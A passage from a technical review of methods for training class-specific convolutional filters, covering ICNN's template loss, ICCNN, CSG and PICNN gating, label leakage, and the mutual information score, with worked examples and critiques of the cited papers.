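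The mutual information in this example is 0.38 bits, far below the maximum of $\log_2 10 = 3.32$ bits. If all the activations become ten times stronger, with the same pattern, it rises to 3.32 bits, even though the maps show exactly where the head is in both cases. True mutual information would not change under this rescaling, but ICNN's loss does because its probabilities come from the templates and an exponential function instead of from counts of where parts occur. The loss measures how sharply the maps fit the templates, and a filter can lower it just by producing stronger activations.

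### Class and position

Zhang, Wu and Zhu show that the loss splits into three terms:

$$\text{Loss}_f = -H(T) + H(T' \mid X) + \sum_x p(T^+, x)\,H(T^+ \mid X = x)$$

The entropy $H(T)$ is constant because the priors are fixed. In the middle term, $T'$ records only whether the template is positive or negative. This term is low if the map makes clear whether the image belongs to the filter's class, so minimizing it should make the filter exclusive to that class. The last term is the remaining uncertainty about which positive template applies. It is low if the activation is concentrated in one place.

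The priors determine how much class exclusivity and position can each contribute to the mutual information. On the 3×3 map, the maximum is 3.32 bits. Whether the template is positive or negative accounts for 0.469 bits, the same as the cat question with ten classes, and position accounts for the other 2.85. On a 14×14 map, the maximum is 7.62 bits, of which class exclusivity accounts for 0.046 and position for the rest. A filter with one strong, sharp peak in every image of every class could therefore come within 0.046 bits of the lowest possible loss if the peaks were spread evenly over the map. In their survey, Ji and colleagues describe ICNN by its spatially localized filters and separately list methods that assign filters to classes.

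The loss also cannot check whether the peak marks the same part in each image. A filter that fires at the ear in one photo and at the paw in the next fits a positive template in both. Zhang, Wu and Zhu expect each filter to settle on one part, which is plausible because a filter is a single detector and the loss discourages it from firing at the ear and the paw together. Testing this requires measurements on annotated images.

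### Where the label comes in

Nothing in the formula for the loss refers to the class of an image. The activation maps determine every $p(x \mid T)$, and the priors are constants. The label comes in only when the training procedure simplifies the gradient. Treating $Z_T$ as a constant, the full gradient for one position of the map is

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{Loss}_f}{\partial x_{ij}} = -\sum_T p(T)\,p(x \mid T)\,t_{ij}\,\log\frac{p(x \mid T)}{p(x)}$$

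(The main text of the paper prints this without the minus sign that its appendix derives. A programmer who copied the printed version would train the filters in the wrong direction.) Zhang, Wu and Zhu replace the sum with a single template $\hat T$:

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{Loss}_f}{\partial x_{ij}} \approx -p(\hat T)\,p(x \mid \hat T)\,\hat t_{ij}\,\log\frac{p(x \mid \hat T)}{p(x)}$$

Choosing $\hat T$ requires a target class for the filter. This is simply the class whose images activate it most, on average, when one sums the activations over the whole map:

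$$\hat c = \arg\max_c\; \operatorname*{mean}_{I \in \mathbf{I}_c} \sum_{i,j} x_{ij}$$

where $\mathbf{I}_c$ is the set of training images of class $c$. If the image belongs to $\hat c$, then $\hat T$ is the positive template for the position of the strongest activation. Otherwise $\hat T$ is the negative template. So the filter's own responses pick its class during training, unlike in the fixed schemes of the 2010s. Several filters can pick the same one, which leaves it to cross-entropy to cover the remaining classes.

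The label thus enters the loss through the choice of template, and the template represents both class and position. ICNN's mutual information therefore differs from one-versus-rest information, which concerns only the class and treats the activation as a single number.

For a cat image that fits its template well, the logarithm is positive, and a training step raises the activation at the peak and lowers it elsewhere. On the 3×3 map, the downward push one step from the peak is a third as strong as the upward push at the peak, and two steps away it equals the upward push. For a ship image that barely activates the filter, the training step lowers the activation everywhere.

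The approximation fails for images of other classes that strongly activate the filter. If we add to the ten images a dog that gives an activation of 18 in the centre, its map has a probability of 0.079 under the negative template, against an average of 0.086 over all templates. The logarithm of this ratio is negative, so the step increases the filter's response to the dog instead of reducing it. Zhang, Wu and Zhu justify the approximation by assuming that each map fits its assigned template far better than any other "after initial learning episodes". The dog's map does not meet this assumption, and updates from the formula alone would never make it do so. Cross-entropy may still correct the filter, since a cat filter that responds to dogs can lead to wrong predictions.

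Each training step adds this gradient, multiplied by a small weight, to the gradient of the classification loss. The weight is proportional to the filter's average peak activation, so the added gradient is scaled up for filters that already activate strongly. In the 2018 published version of *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, the weight also falls as $1/t$, where $t$ is the number of the current pass through the training images. The method applies the loss to the top convolutional layer and to a new layer inserted above it. The new layer and the fully connected layers are trained from scratch, and the other layers start with parameters from a network trained on ImageNet.

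### What the journal version changed

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification*, restated the loss as the mutual information between a filter's maps and the location of its part. The possible locations are the $n^2$ positions plus a dummy location for images without the part. The templates are now used only to calculate $p(x \mid \mu)$, the likelihood of a map given a location. The formulas and the values they give are otherwise the same, though in practice $\beta$ now starts near 4 and is updated during training.

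The journal version also corrects a slip in the conference paper, which claimed that a filter for a single part maximises the mutual information between the input image and the activation maps. The conference paper itself explained that such a filter "forgets" irrelevant detail, which lowers the mutual information, so the journal version says "minimizes" instead.

A more useful addition is a set of experiments that separate the effect of the filter loss from that of the mask. The conference paper compared ordinary networks with networks that had the loss, the mask and an extra layer, so readers couldn't tell which of the three caused an improvement. In the new experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained networks with the mask but without the loss, and ordinary networks with an extra layer.

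One comparison measures the share of a filter's activation, before masking, that falls inside the positive area of its mask. In VGG-16, a standard network, this share averaged 0.57 with the loss and 0.37 without it across six animals. It also rose by about 0.2 in two smaller networks. An evenly spread 14×14 map would have a share of at most 0.13, so the mask alone already concentrates the activation, and the loss concentrates it further. Even with the loss, more than two fifths of the activation in VGG-16 lies outside the positive area. After masking, the peak's location was about equally stable with and without the loss.

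Another comparison is relevant to class exclusivity. Zhang and colleagues recorded the highest activation in each filter's map for every image, then averaged these values separately for images of the target class and images of other classes. They trained three networks to classify animals, each in two versions with different classification losses: softmax, which treats the classes as competing alternatives, and logistic, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question.

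| Network and classification loss | With filter loss: target / other classes | Mask only: target / other classes |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-M, logistic | 107.9 / 7.5 | 18.6 / 6.3 |
| VGG-S, logistic | 32.1 / 10.5 | 18.9 / 8.2 |
| VGG-16, logistic | 948.9 / 81.5 | 40.5 / 12.9 |
| VGG-M, softmax | 6.2 / 1.1 | 4.7 / 1.1 |
| VGG-S, softmax | 18.8 / 3.1 | 11.5 / 2.3 |
| VGG-16, softmax | 106.7 / 5.1 | 67.0 / 6.0 |

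The ratio of filters' activations on their target class to those on other classes rose in all six cases, from 3.1 to 11.6 for VGG-16 with the logistic loss and from 4.3 to 5.6 for VGG-M with softmax. The loss therefore makes filters more class-specific in relative terms, though some gap would appear in any network because the target is defined as the class that activates the filter most. Activations on other classes rose in four cases, stayed level in one and fell in one, so the wider gap comes mostly from much stronger responses to the target class. This is expected, because filters can lower the loss by activating more strongly.

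Zhang and colleagues list several limits of the method. It assumes that each image contains a single object and that no two classes share a part. They defend the second assumption by arguing that the eyes of dogs and cats appear in different surroundings. The loss suits only high layers and cannot represent textures. With many classes, each gets only a few filters, which may lower accuracy unless the layer is very large. Any one-class code has this shortage, but it is worse for ICNN because a class may need separate filters for its head, torso and legs. The experiments used at most 30 classes, and accuracy rose when the network had to tell several animals apart but fell when it had to tell one animal from random images.

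Both versions leave out residual networks, such as ResNet-18. These networks have skip connections, which add the input of a block of layers to its output, so each map after the addition sums the outputs of filters in different layers. A peak in the map might come from any of these filters, so a loss on the map doesn't act on a single filter. Zhang, Wu and Zhu said they left out these networks "to simplify the story", and did not claim that the loss would fail on them. A later group that included Quanshi Zhang trained ICNN versions of ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, another network with many connections between layers, as baselines for a successor method.

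### Groups of filters in place of templates

That successor is the compositional CNN (ICCNN), which Shen, Wei and colleagues introduced in *Interpretable Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021). They objected that a template with one compact peak can describe a bird's head but not the sky behind the bird, or a part with a long or irregular shape. The new loss uses no templates, masks or mutual information, so the change is larger than the relaxation of ICNN's shape assumptions that *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) describes.

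ICCNN divides the filters of a layer into $K$ groups, $A_1$ to $A_K$, and trains the filters in a group to respond to the same region of the image. The similarity of two filters is the correlation between their activation maps across the training images, plus 1 to keep it from being negative:

$$s_{ij} = \rho_{ij} + 1, \qquad \text{Loss} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{W_k}{V_k}$$

Here $W_k$ is the sum of $s_{ij}$ over all $i$ and $j$ in group $A_k$, and $V_k$ is the sum over all $i$ in the group and all $j$ in the layer. Each fraction is the similarity within a group divided by the group's similarity to the whole layer. With four filters in two groups of two, each fraction is 8/16 and the loss is $-1$ if all four maps are identical. If the maps are identical within each group and uncorrelated between groups, each fraction is 8/12 and the loss is $-1.33$. The region can have any shape, so a group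 can cover a patch of sky or a beak.

Training alternates between learning the groups and learning the filters. When the network's weights are fixed, minimising this loss over the possible groupings is the same problem as spectral clustering, which divides a graph of similarities into groups with weak links between them. Ordinary gradient steps then adjust the weights while the groups stay fixed. Shen and colleagues regrouped the filters once per pass through the training images.

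The drawback of grouping filters is redundancy. With the usual setting of five groups, a layer of 512 filters has about a hundred filters per group, all trained to produce nearly the same map. Shen and colleagues regard this as an advantage because the filters in a group confirm each other, and the small differences between them capture variations of the same part.

The grouping loss contains no class label, so nothing in it ties a filter to a class. When the task is to separate one class from random images, ICCNN adds only the classification loss. For several classes, Shen and colleagues added another term. Let $z_p$ list the average activation of each group for image $p$. Then

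$$L_{\text{multi}} = -\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{\sum_{p,q \in \mathbf{I}_c} z_p \cdot z_q}{\sum_{p \in \mathbf{I}_c,\, q \in \mathbf{I}} z_p \cdot z_q}$$

where $\mathbf{I}$ is the set of all training images. The term rewards images of one class for activating the same groups, and images of different classes for activating different ones. Activations are never negative, so the product $z_p \cdot z_q$ is zero only if no group fires for both images. The term therefore reaches its minimum of $-C$ only when no group fires for two classes. Shen and colleagues state a milder aim, groups that respond to "very few categories", and give the term a weight of 0.1. They used 16 groups for six animals and avoided tasks with many classes, for the same reason as before: each class would get too few filters. ICCNN thus gives up class-specificity as a requirement on single filters, but keeps some pressure towards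 it at the level of groups.

Shen and colleagues also object that class-specific filters, such as those of Liang and colleagues, cannot represent finer patterns such as parts and regions. This overstates the conflict, since a filter for cat heads is specific to both a class and a part. The two goals do conflict for patterns that several classes share. A person could easily name what a filter for the sky behind birds and aeroplanes responds to, but the filter would score poorly on any test that matches each filter to a single class.

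## Gates that assign filters to classes

ICNN's template loss depends far more on where a filter fires than on which class it fires for. The Class-Specific Gate (CSG) of Liang and colleagues ignores position. In some training epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training images), the classifier receives a filter's activation only if the image belongs to a class assigned to that filter. The network must then recognise planes using only the filters assigned to planes. It learns these assignments during training.

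### The gate matrix

CSG records the assignment in a matrix $G$ with one row for each of the $C$ classes and one column for each of the $K$ filters in the last convolutional layer. The entry $G_{ck}$ lies between 0 and 1 and gives the share of filter $k$'s activation that passes when the image shows class $c$. The network has two paths with the same weights. In the standard path, the final linear layer receives the activations unchanged. In the gated path, the gate first multiplies each activation $h_k$ by $G_{yk}$, where $y$ is the training image's label.

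Ideally, each column of $G$ would be one-hot, with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so that each filter belongs to exactly one class. Liang and colleagues call a layer's filters "ideally class-specific" if some such matrix lets the gated path classify about as well as the standard path. They gave up this strict version because classes often share high-level features, as cars and trucks share wheels, and because gradient descent can't search among matrices of zeros and ones.

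The relaxed version allows any entry between 0 and 1, as long as the largest entry in each column is 1. Every filter therefore stays fully open for at least one class and may be partly or fully open for others. With $\theta$ for the network's weights, the full loss is

$$L(\theta, G) = L_{CE} + \lambda_1 L_{CE}^{G} + \lambda_2\, d\big(\lVert G\rVert_1,\, g\big), \qquad d(a,g) = \psi\big(\max(a-g,\,0)\big)$$

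Here $L_{CE}$ is the cross-entropy of the standard path and $L_{CE}^{G}$ is that of the gated path. $\lVert G\rVert_1$ is the sum of the gate entries, $g$ is a budget for that sum, and $\psi$ is a norm such as the absolute value. The last term encourages sparsity only when the sum exceeds the budget. The budget must be at least $K$, because each of the $K$ columns contributes at least 1.

The published figures imply budgets of 1 class per filter on CIFAR-10, 1.2 on a task with six animals, and 100 on ImageNet, while the learned gates came to 1.0, 1.2 and 1.6. On CIFAR-10 the sum could reach its budget only if every column was one-hot, so the relaxation should not have changed the final matrix. Yet the same paper describes 20 networks trained on CIFAR-10 in which each class had about six filters to itself and all classes shared about four more. These results are hard to reconcile unless the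 gates of the shared filters were all well below 1, which the constraint is supposed to prevent. On ImageNet, where classes outnumber filters, 1.6 classes per filter is only about 0.8 of a filter per class.

After each gradient step on $G$, a projection restores the constraint by dividing each column by its largest entry and setting negative entries to zero. Suppose a filter's gate is 0.5 for planes and 1 for ships, and the sparsity term lowers both by 0.05. The entries become 0.45 and 0.95, and the division changes them to 0.47 and 1, so only the filter's assignment to planes ends up weaker.

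The division can also make the gates sparser without the sparsity term. If the classification loss pushes the largest entry up to 1.05, the division shrinks all the others by a factor of 1.05. Liang and colleagues attribute ImageNet gates that fall far below the budget to the projection. This explanation makes sense with 1,000 classes, because each row of the matrix gets a gradient only from images of its own class but can shrink at every step.

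Liang and colleagues alternate between gated and standard epochs. They argue that joint training, which runs both paths on every image and minimises the whole loss at once, converges poorly because the gate blocks most filters and so makes the gradient through the gated path much weaker than the gradient through the ungated path. In gated epochs, the optimiser updates the weights and the gates with $\lambda_1 L_{CE}^{G} + \lambda_2 d$. In standard epochs, it updates only the weights, with ordinary cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, one epoch in three is gated. For the animals, they fine-tuned a pretrained network with ten standard epochs, then gated two epochs in three, with a learning rate 100 times higher in the gated epochs. Accuracy fluctuates early on as the epochs alternate but ends slightly higher than with joint training.

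### A plane image in a small network

Take a network with three classes (plane, cat and ship) and six filters, partway through training. The table follows one image of a plane.

| Filter | Gate for plane / cat / ship | Weight to plane / cat / ship | Activation | Activation after the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 / 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 / 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 / 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 / 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 / 1 / 0 | 1 / 1 / 0 | 2 | 0 |
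| 4 | 0 / 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 / 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 / 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 / 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.5 / 0 / 1 | 0.5 / 0 / 0.5 | 2 | 1 |

In the standard path, the scores for plane, cat and ship are 5, 2 and 2, which gives a plane probability of 0.91 and a loss of 0.095. Much of the plane score comes from filter 3, which the gate matrix assigns to cats but which also fires for planes. The gated path removes filter 3, the scores fall to 2.5, 0 and 0.5, and the loss doubles to 0.197.

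In a gated epoch, the optimiser can lower this loss by strengthening filters 1 and 2, for instance by making them respond more strongly to planes, or by opening the gate of filter 3 for planes. If this image made up the whole batch, opening the gate would at first reduce the gated cross-entropy by 0.22 per unit. The gates sum to 6.5, so with a budget of 6 and the absolute value for $\psi$, each unit would also add $\lambda_2$ to the loss. The gate opens if $0.22\lambda_1$ is greater than $\lambda_2$, and this comparison determines whether two classes share a filter in CSG.

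If the gate stays shut, filter 3 gets no gradient from plane images in the gated path, since its activation there is multiplied by zero. Gated epochs therefore don't directly stop it from firing for planes, but they change the classifier weights so that standard epochs do. In gated epochs, cat images reach the classifier only through filters 3 and 4, so training raises the weight from filter 3 to the cat score and lowers its weight to the plane score. Suppose these weights become 2 and 0. When the same plane image appears again in a standard epoch, its scores are 3 for plane, 4 for cat and 2 for ship. The network now classifies it as a cat, so minimizing cross-entropy lowers filter 3's response to planes.

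CSG does not compute mutual information during training, but the gate should still raise a filter's one-versus-rest information, because when a filter stops firing for other classes, its output leaves less uncertainty about whether an image belongs to its own class. If filter 3 is either on or off and the three classes are equally frequent, its information about cats rises from 0.252 bits to the maximum of 0.918 bits once it stops firing for planes.

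A new image has no label to select a row of $G$, so the gated path can't classify it. At test time the network runs only the standard path, which uses all the filters. Any remaining class-specificity must be in the filters' weights.

### What happens to the filters' weights

To examine those weights, Liang and colleagues trained two networks with gates fixed in advance, which made the groups of filters tidier. In one, a ResNet-20, each of ten classes had six filters to itself and all classes shared four more. In the other, an AlexNet, each class had 25 filters to itself and all classes shared six. The results thus come from the kind of rigid assignment that CSG was meant to replace, though the numbers for ResNet-20 were typical of the 20 networks with learned gates.

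The similarity of two filters here is the cosine of the angle between their weights, which is 1 if the weights point in the same direction and 0 if they are orthogonal. Under standard training, similar pairs were scattered at random across the table of cosines. With the gates, filters of the same class were highly correlated and those of different classes were almost uncorrelated, so the table had blocks of high values along its diagonal.

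They also calculated a single number for the correlation between classes. For each class they picked the filters that it activates most strongly, then averaged the cosines between filters picked for different classes. With the gates, this average was about half as large as under standard training in both networks. Some of the drop may come from how they define the number. An entangled filter can be among the strongest for both cats and dogs, and the formula then compares it with itself, which gives a cosine of 1. Reducing this overlap lowers the average even if no two filters become more orthogonal. (Near-orthogonality is also unremarkable in itself for vectors this long. A filter in the last layer of a ResNet-20 has 576 weights, and two random vectors of that length typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in size.)

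Liang, Ouyang and colleagues, in *Appendix for Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, give a geometric reason. Let $V$ be the space spanned by the features that the previous layer produces for cats. A cat filter should respond to these features as strongly as possible, so its weights should lie roughly within $V$. The gate blocks a dog filter whenever the image shows a cat. For the two paths' outputs to stay similar, the dog filter should barely respond to cats in the standard path either, so its weights should be roughly perpendicular to $V$, and hence to the cat filter's weights.

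The paper describes its argument as intuitive, and the argument has gaps. No term in the loss compares the outputs of the two paths. The outputs are similar only because both paths have to predict the same labels with the same classifier. A filter can also output zero for cats without being perpendicular to $V$, because the network sets negative responses to zero, so weights that point away from cat features work too. The argument gives a better reason for filters of different classes not to be positively correlated than for them to be orthogonal.

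Liang and colleagues conclude that CSG makes filters less redundant. This holds between classes, because no filter can be a linear combination of filters from an orthogonal group. Within a class, however, they found strong correlations, which suggest that the filters partly duplicate each other, as in ICCNN's groups.

The gates also changed the activations. Liang and colleagues applied k-means, a clustering method that uses no labels, to the activations of a ResNet-20 with fixed gates. The groups of filters active in the cluster centres closely matched the gate matrix, while standard training did not produce such clear groups. With learned gates, the average activations for correctly classified images of a class pointed in much the same direction as that class's row of $G$.

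The match was much worse for misclassified images, and similar pairs such as car and truck or ship and plane were mixed up. Liang and colleagues suggest that shared filters cause these errors, and take this as some evidence that differentiated filters help accuracy. But the classifier uses only the activations, so a truck misclassified as a car must have activations that resemble a car's, whether or not the filters are shared.

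### PICNN samples the gates

Guo and colleagues kept the two paths but replaced CSG's partial gates with random on-off ones. PICNN learns a correspondence matrix $P$, again with a row for each class and a column for each filter, whose entry $P_{ck}$ is the probability that filter $k$ belongs to the cluster of class $c$. For an image assigned to class $c$, each filter gets its own random draw:

$$z_k \sim \text{Bernoulli}(P_{ck}), \qquad \tilde h_k = z_k h_k$$

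A CSG gate of 0.5 always halves a filter's activation, whereas a PICNN probability of 0.5 passes the full activation about half the time and blocks it otherwise. PICNN's classifier therefore never receives a weakened activation.

The unmasked activations go through what Guo and colleagues call the discrimination pathway, and the masked ones go through the interpretation pathway. Both use the same classifier, and PICNN trains on the two cross-entropies together:

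$$L = L_{dis} + \lambda L_{int}, \qquad \lambda = 2$$

With $\lambda = 0$ this is standard training. When Guo and colleagues raised $\lambda$ from 0 to 10 on CIFAR-10, the accuracy of both pathways stayed stable, and the filters' MIS rose with some fluctuation. Liang and colleagues alternated epochs because the gated gradient was weak. Guo and colleagues don't alternate, and the weak gradient may matter less in their method because $L_{int}$ counts double and the networks start from ImageNet weights.

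PICNN has no sparsity term and no limit on how many classes a filter can serve. If every entry of $P$ were 1, the two pathways would be identical and $L_{int}$ would equal $L_{dis}$. The incentive to block filters must therefore come from cross-entropy. If a ship filter fires weakly on a plane image and adds to the ship score, blocking it for planes makes the prediction more confident. Clusters can still overlap, because the draws for different filters and classes are independent.

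Random draws raise a problem for training, since a value that jumps between 0 and 1 has no useful derivative with respect to $P$. PICNN's solution is to draw a number $\epsilon_k$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and write

$$z_k = P_{ck} + \eta_k, \qquad \eta_k = \begin{cases} 1 - P_{ck} & \text{if } P_{ck} \ge \epsilon_k \\ -P_{ck} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If $P_{ck}$ is 0.7 and $\epsilon_k$ is 0.4, then $\eta_k$ is 0.3 and $z_k$ is 1. If $\epsilon_k$ is 0.9, then $\eta_k$ is $-0.7$ and $z_k$ is 0. The filter is on 70% of the time, matching $P_{ck}$. The optimiser treats $\eta_k$ as a constant when it calculates the gradient, so the derivative of $z_k$ with respect to $P_{ck}$ is 1 and the gradient passes through as if there had been no draw.

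An alternative is Gumbel-Softmax, which adds random noise to the scores for each option and applies a softmax so sharp that the result is almost one-hot. Guo and colleagues argue that it is a biased approximation and that the bias builds up during training. Their own method is biased too, however. They prove that $z_k$ has the right distribution, which doesn't make the gradient right. The expected loss is $P_{ck}L(1) + (1-P_{ck})L(0)$, where $L(1)$ and $L(0)$ are the losses with the filter on and off, so its true slope is $L(1) - L(0)$. The method instead uses the slope of the loss at whichever value came up. On average the two agree if the loss is a straight line in $z_k$, but cross-entropy is curved. (Machine learning researchers know this shortcut as the straight-through estimator.)

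Guo and colleagues found that the two sampling methods performed almost equally in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, except when the class's cluster was missing. With all filters, accuracy was 95.0% for Gumbel-Softmax and 95.1% for Bernoulli sampling. With only the class's own cluster, it was 94.6% and 94.8%. The MIS was 0.240 and 0.243. Without the cluster, accuracy was still 91.0% for Gumbel-Softmax but only 33.3% for Bernoulli sampling, so in the Gumbel-Softmax network the rest of the layer could evidently substitute for the cluster.

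Guo and colleagues suggest that the approximation is responsible, but the size of the clusters could also contribute. Gumbel-Softmax imitates picking the single best class for each filter, which puts each filter in only one cluster, while independent draws can put a filter in several. Removing a larger cluster leaves fewer filters. A single comparison on one network can't separate these explanations.

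PICNN adds little computing time because the two pathways share every convolutional layer and only the classifier runs twice. Guo and colleagues report an overhead of no more than 5%. In their timings of four large networks, training took at most 1% longer, and the largest increase was 4.6%, for inference with a ResNet-152. A user who only wants predictions could avoid the inference overhead by running the discrimination pathway alone.

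### The label leak

When the true label selects the gate, the pattern of open filters reveals the class of the image. A classifier can then get the right answer from that pattern without any information from the filters. Guo and colleagues call this label leakage.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that there are three classes and six filters, two per class, and that every filter has an activation of 1 for every image, so the filters contain no information about the class. Each filter has a weight of 5 to its own class and zero to the others. For an image of a plane, the gate leaves only the two plane filters open, so the scores are 10, 0 and 0 and the gated loss is 0.0001. The gated path classifies every training image correctly. In the standard path, all three scores are 10, so the network does no better than chance and the loss is 1.10.

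When Guo and colleagues trained PICNN with the true label, $L_{int}$ quickly dropped to zero. A loss of zero has no gradient, so from then on the interpretation pathway no longer influenced the filters.

To fix this, they select the row of $P$ with a pseudo-label $\tilde y$, drawn at random from the class probabilities that the discrimination pathway predicts. If this pathway gives an image of a plane probabilities of 0.6 for plane, 0.3 for ship and 0.1 for cat, the interpretation pathway uses the ship cluster 30% of the time. The loss still compares the final prediction with the true label. They apply the same trick as before to the draw, writing the pseudo-label as the vector of predicted probabilities plus a constant, so that the gradient also reaches the predictions.

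In the extreme example, the discrimination pathway gives each class a probability of one third, so the pseudo-label is wrong two times out of three. When it is wrong, the interpretation pathway predicts the wrong class with near certainty and has a loss of 10. Its average loss is therefore about 6.7, so useless filters now give a much higher loss than guessing. Any information in the mask has to come from the image, through the filters. As the predictions improve, the pseudo-label matches the true label more often. In Guo and colleagues' training runs, the loss no longer collapsed.

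CSG selects its gates with the true label, so its gated path has the same leak. The standard epochs offer some protection, because they train the same weights without a gate and useless filters would fail there. They also prevent the leak from inflating CSG's test accuracy. But they don't guarantee class-specific filters, because the linear layer can also use mixed ones. With $g_1 = 2h_1 + h_2$ and $g_2 = h_1 + 2h_2$ from the earlier example, it scores cats as $(2g_1 - g_2)/3$ and dogs as $(2g_2 - g_1)/3$.

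Suppose $g_1$ is assigned to cats and $g_2$ to dogs. A cat with $h_1 = 1$ gives $g_1 = 2$ and $g_2 = 1$, and the standard path scores it 1 for cat and 0 for dog. In the gated path only $g_1$ is open, and the scores are 4/3 and $-2/3$, which favor cat by a wider margin. Dogs work the same way. The gate matrix is one-hot, and as all the activations grow stronger, both cross-entropies go to zero. CSG's loss therefore approaches its minimum, even though each filter still responds to the other class half as strongly as to its own.

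The same example applies to PICNN. The discrimination pathway recognises cats and dogs correctly, so the pseudo-label is nearly always right, and the mask passes it on to the interpretation pathway. The pseudo-label therefore rules out useless filters but not mixed ones. Neither method's loss directly penalises a filter for firing on the wrong class, so how far the filters separate depends on the course of training and has to be measured.

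Measurements of CSG's MIS conflict. Liang and colleagues found a higher MIS with the gates than with standard training on all three of their datasets, which suggests that the leak did not make the method ineffective. Guo and colleagues ran CSG on a ResNet-18 and found a lower MIS than with standard training. The leak could explain this, but so could a poor choice of budget or schedule. Training CSG with a pseudo-label and no other change would help show whether the leak was the cause.

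### Later methods keep the label out of the forward pass

Several later methods avoid the leak by using the label only in the loss or the gradient. In *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters*, Padalkar, Lee and colleagues (2025) wanted to replace a CNN's final layers with readable if-then rules, such as "if filter 12 is on and filter 40 is off, it is a bathroom". Such rules need filters that are either on or off, and rounding ordinary activations to those two values after training loses information.

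Their method starts with a matrix of zeros and ones that assigns a fixed number of filters to each class, either those that the class activates most or a random choice. For each image, the overall strength of a filter's map, minus a threshold for that filter, goes through a sigmoid function, which squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. Call the result $s_{nk}$ for image $n$ and filter $k$, and let the target $t_{nk}$ be 1 if the matrix assigns the filter to the image's class and 0 otherwise. The added loss is

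$$L_{sparsity} = -\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{n,k}\Big[t_{nk}\log s_{nk} + (1-t_{nk})\log(1-s_{nk})\Big]$$

This loss directly penalises a filter for firing on the wrong class, such as a bathroom filter firing for a bedroom, whereas CSG and PICNN penalise it only through the classifier. For a filter assigned to one class, the formula is also the cross-entropy of the small one-filter classifier described earlier, so lowering it raises a guaranteed minimum for the filter's one-versus-rest information. The loss comes closer to maximising that information than either gating method does, though Padalkar and colleagues don't present it in these terms.

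The drawback is that Padalkar and colleagues return to fixed assignments, with the same number of filters for every class. They report that their rules were on average 9% more accurate and 53% smaller than those of the previous best method, and came within 3% of the original CNN's accuracy. The previous method also trained sparse class-specific filters, but did not push their outputs towards 0 and 1.

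Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, apply the mask only to the training signal as it travels backwards. All units contribute to the output, but an image updates only the part of the network that the user has assigned to its class. The classifier never receives a masked input, so the pattern of the mask cannot reveal the label. They tested this on an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs it. The code had 32 numbers. Images of the digits 0 to 4 could update only one half of the code, and images of 5 to 9 only the other half.

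To check the separation, Cloud and colleagues trained a second decoder on the half of the code reserved for 5 to 9. It could reconstruct those digits but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. The result was stable over 20 runs. This is a demanding test, because a code trained on only one set of digits normally works well for the other set too. Blocking updates doesn't stop a unit from responding to the wrong digits, so they also penalised the total size of the code. They also describe extending the method to a ResNet trained on CIFAR images, though most of their work concerns language models and removing unwanted capabilities.

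Gates can also depend on the image alone. *Class-Specific Branch Attention for Mitigating Gradient Interference under Class Imbalance* (2026) gives each of several branches its own small network, which computes 768 gate values between 0 and 1 from the averaged feature maps. These gates need no label, so they work on new images. But they belong to branches rather than classes, and no branch is assigned a class to specialise in, so the method doesn't produce a table matching filters to classes.

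A learned table of this kind does appear in Ghader, Kheradpisheh and colleagues (2026), in *Forward-Only Convolutional Neural Networks with Learnable Channel–Class Assignment*. They train each layer on its own loss, without sending the error back through the network. Earlier methods of this type divided a layer's filters (its channels) into a fixed group for each class. Ghader and colleagues instead give each filter a row of learned numbers, one per class, and a softmax turns the row into shares that add up to 1:

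$$M_{kc} = \frac{e^{U_{kc}}}{\sum_{j} e^{U_{kj}}}, \qquad \text{score}_c = \sum_k a_k M_{kc}$$

where $a_k$ summarises filter $k$'s activation map. The matrix acts as the layer's own classifier, and the same matrix applies to every image, so it can't leak the label. Two small terms in the loss encourage each filter to concentrate on a few classes and different classes to use different filters.

In a 17-layer network, the method with gates reached 89.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 86.2% for the best method with fixed groups. On CIFAR-100 the gap was wider, with scores of 63.5% and 53.1%, though ordinary backpropagation reached 70.7%. On CIFAR-10, a four-layer version with half as many filters still did better than fixed groups with the full number. These gains fit the old objection to fixed groups, that nobody knows in advance how many filters a class needs. However, the comparison doesn't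 isolate the effect of the gates, because Ghader and colleagues also changed how a layer summarises and normalises its maps and how it contributes to the final prediction.

The two terms that encourage class-specific filters contributed little to the gains. On CIFAR-10, the new method beat fixed groups by 2.6 to 4.5 percentage points without them, depending on the network, and including both terms added at most another 0.9 points. Ghader and colleagues also describe the first term in two opposite ways. Their formula minimises the entropy of each filter's shares, which favours filters for a few classes, but in their discussion they say "entropy maximization" keeps the assignment from collapsing onto a few dominant filters.

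## The mutual information score and its limits

The usual measure of how class-specific a layer's filters are is the mutual information score (MIS), which Liang and colleagues proposed. They fill a matrix $M$ with one-versus-rest information, one row per filter and one column per class, and average the highest entry in each row:

$$M_{kc} = I(h_k;Y_c), \qquad \mathrm{MIS} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max_c M_{kc}$$

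For example, a layer might have three filters and ten equally frequent classes. The first filter fires only for cats, so the largest entry in its row is 0.325 nats. The second fires for cats, dogs and ships, so its largest entry is 0.134 nats. The third never fires, so its largest entry is zero. The MIS is the average of these three values, 0.153 nats.

Because of this averaging, idle filters lower the score. Suppose a layer of 64 filters contains one perfect detector for each of the ten classes and 54 filters that never fire. This layer is about as easy to read as a layer can be, but its MIS is only 0.051. Deleting the idle filters would raise the score to 0.325 without changing any predictions. Duplicates have the opposite effect, as in the earlier layer of 64 ship filters, which gets the maximum. Averaging the largest entry in each column instead of each row would give that layer only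 0.043, because ships would have a filter with 0.325 nats but every other class would have at best 0.011.

### What average pooling discards

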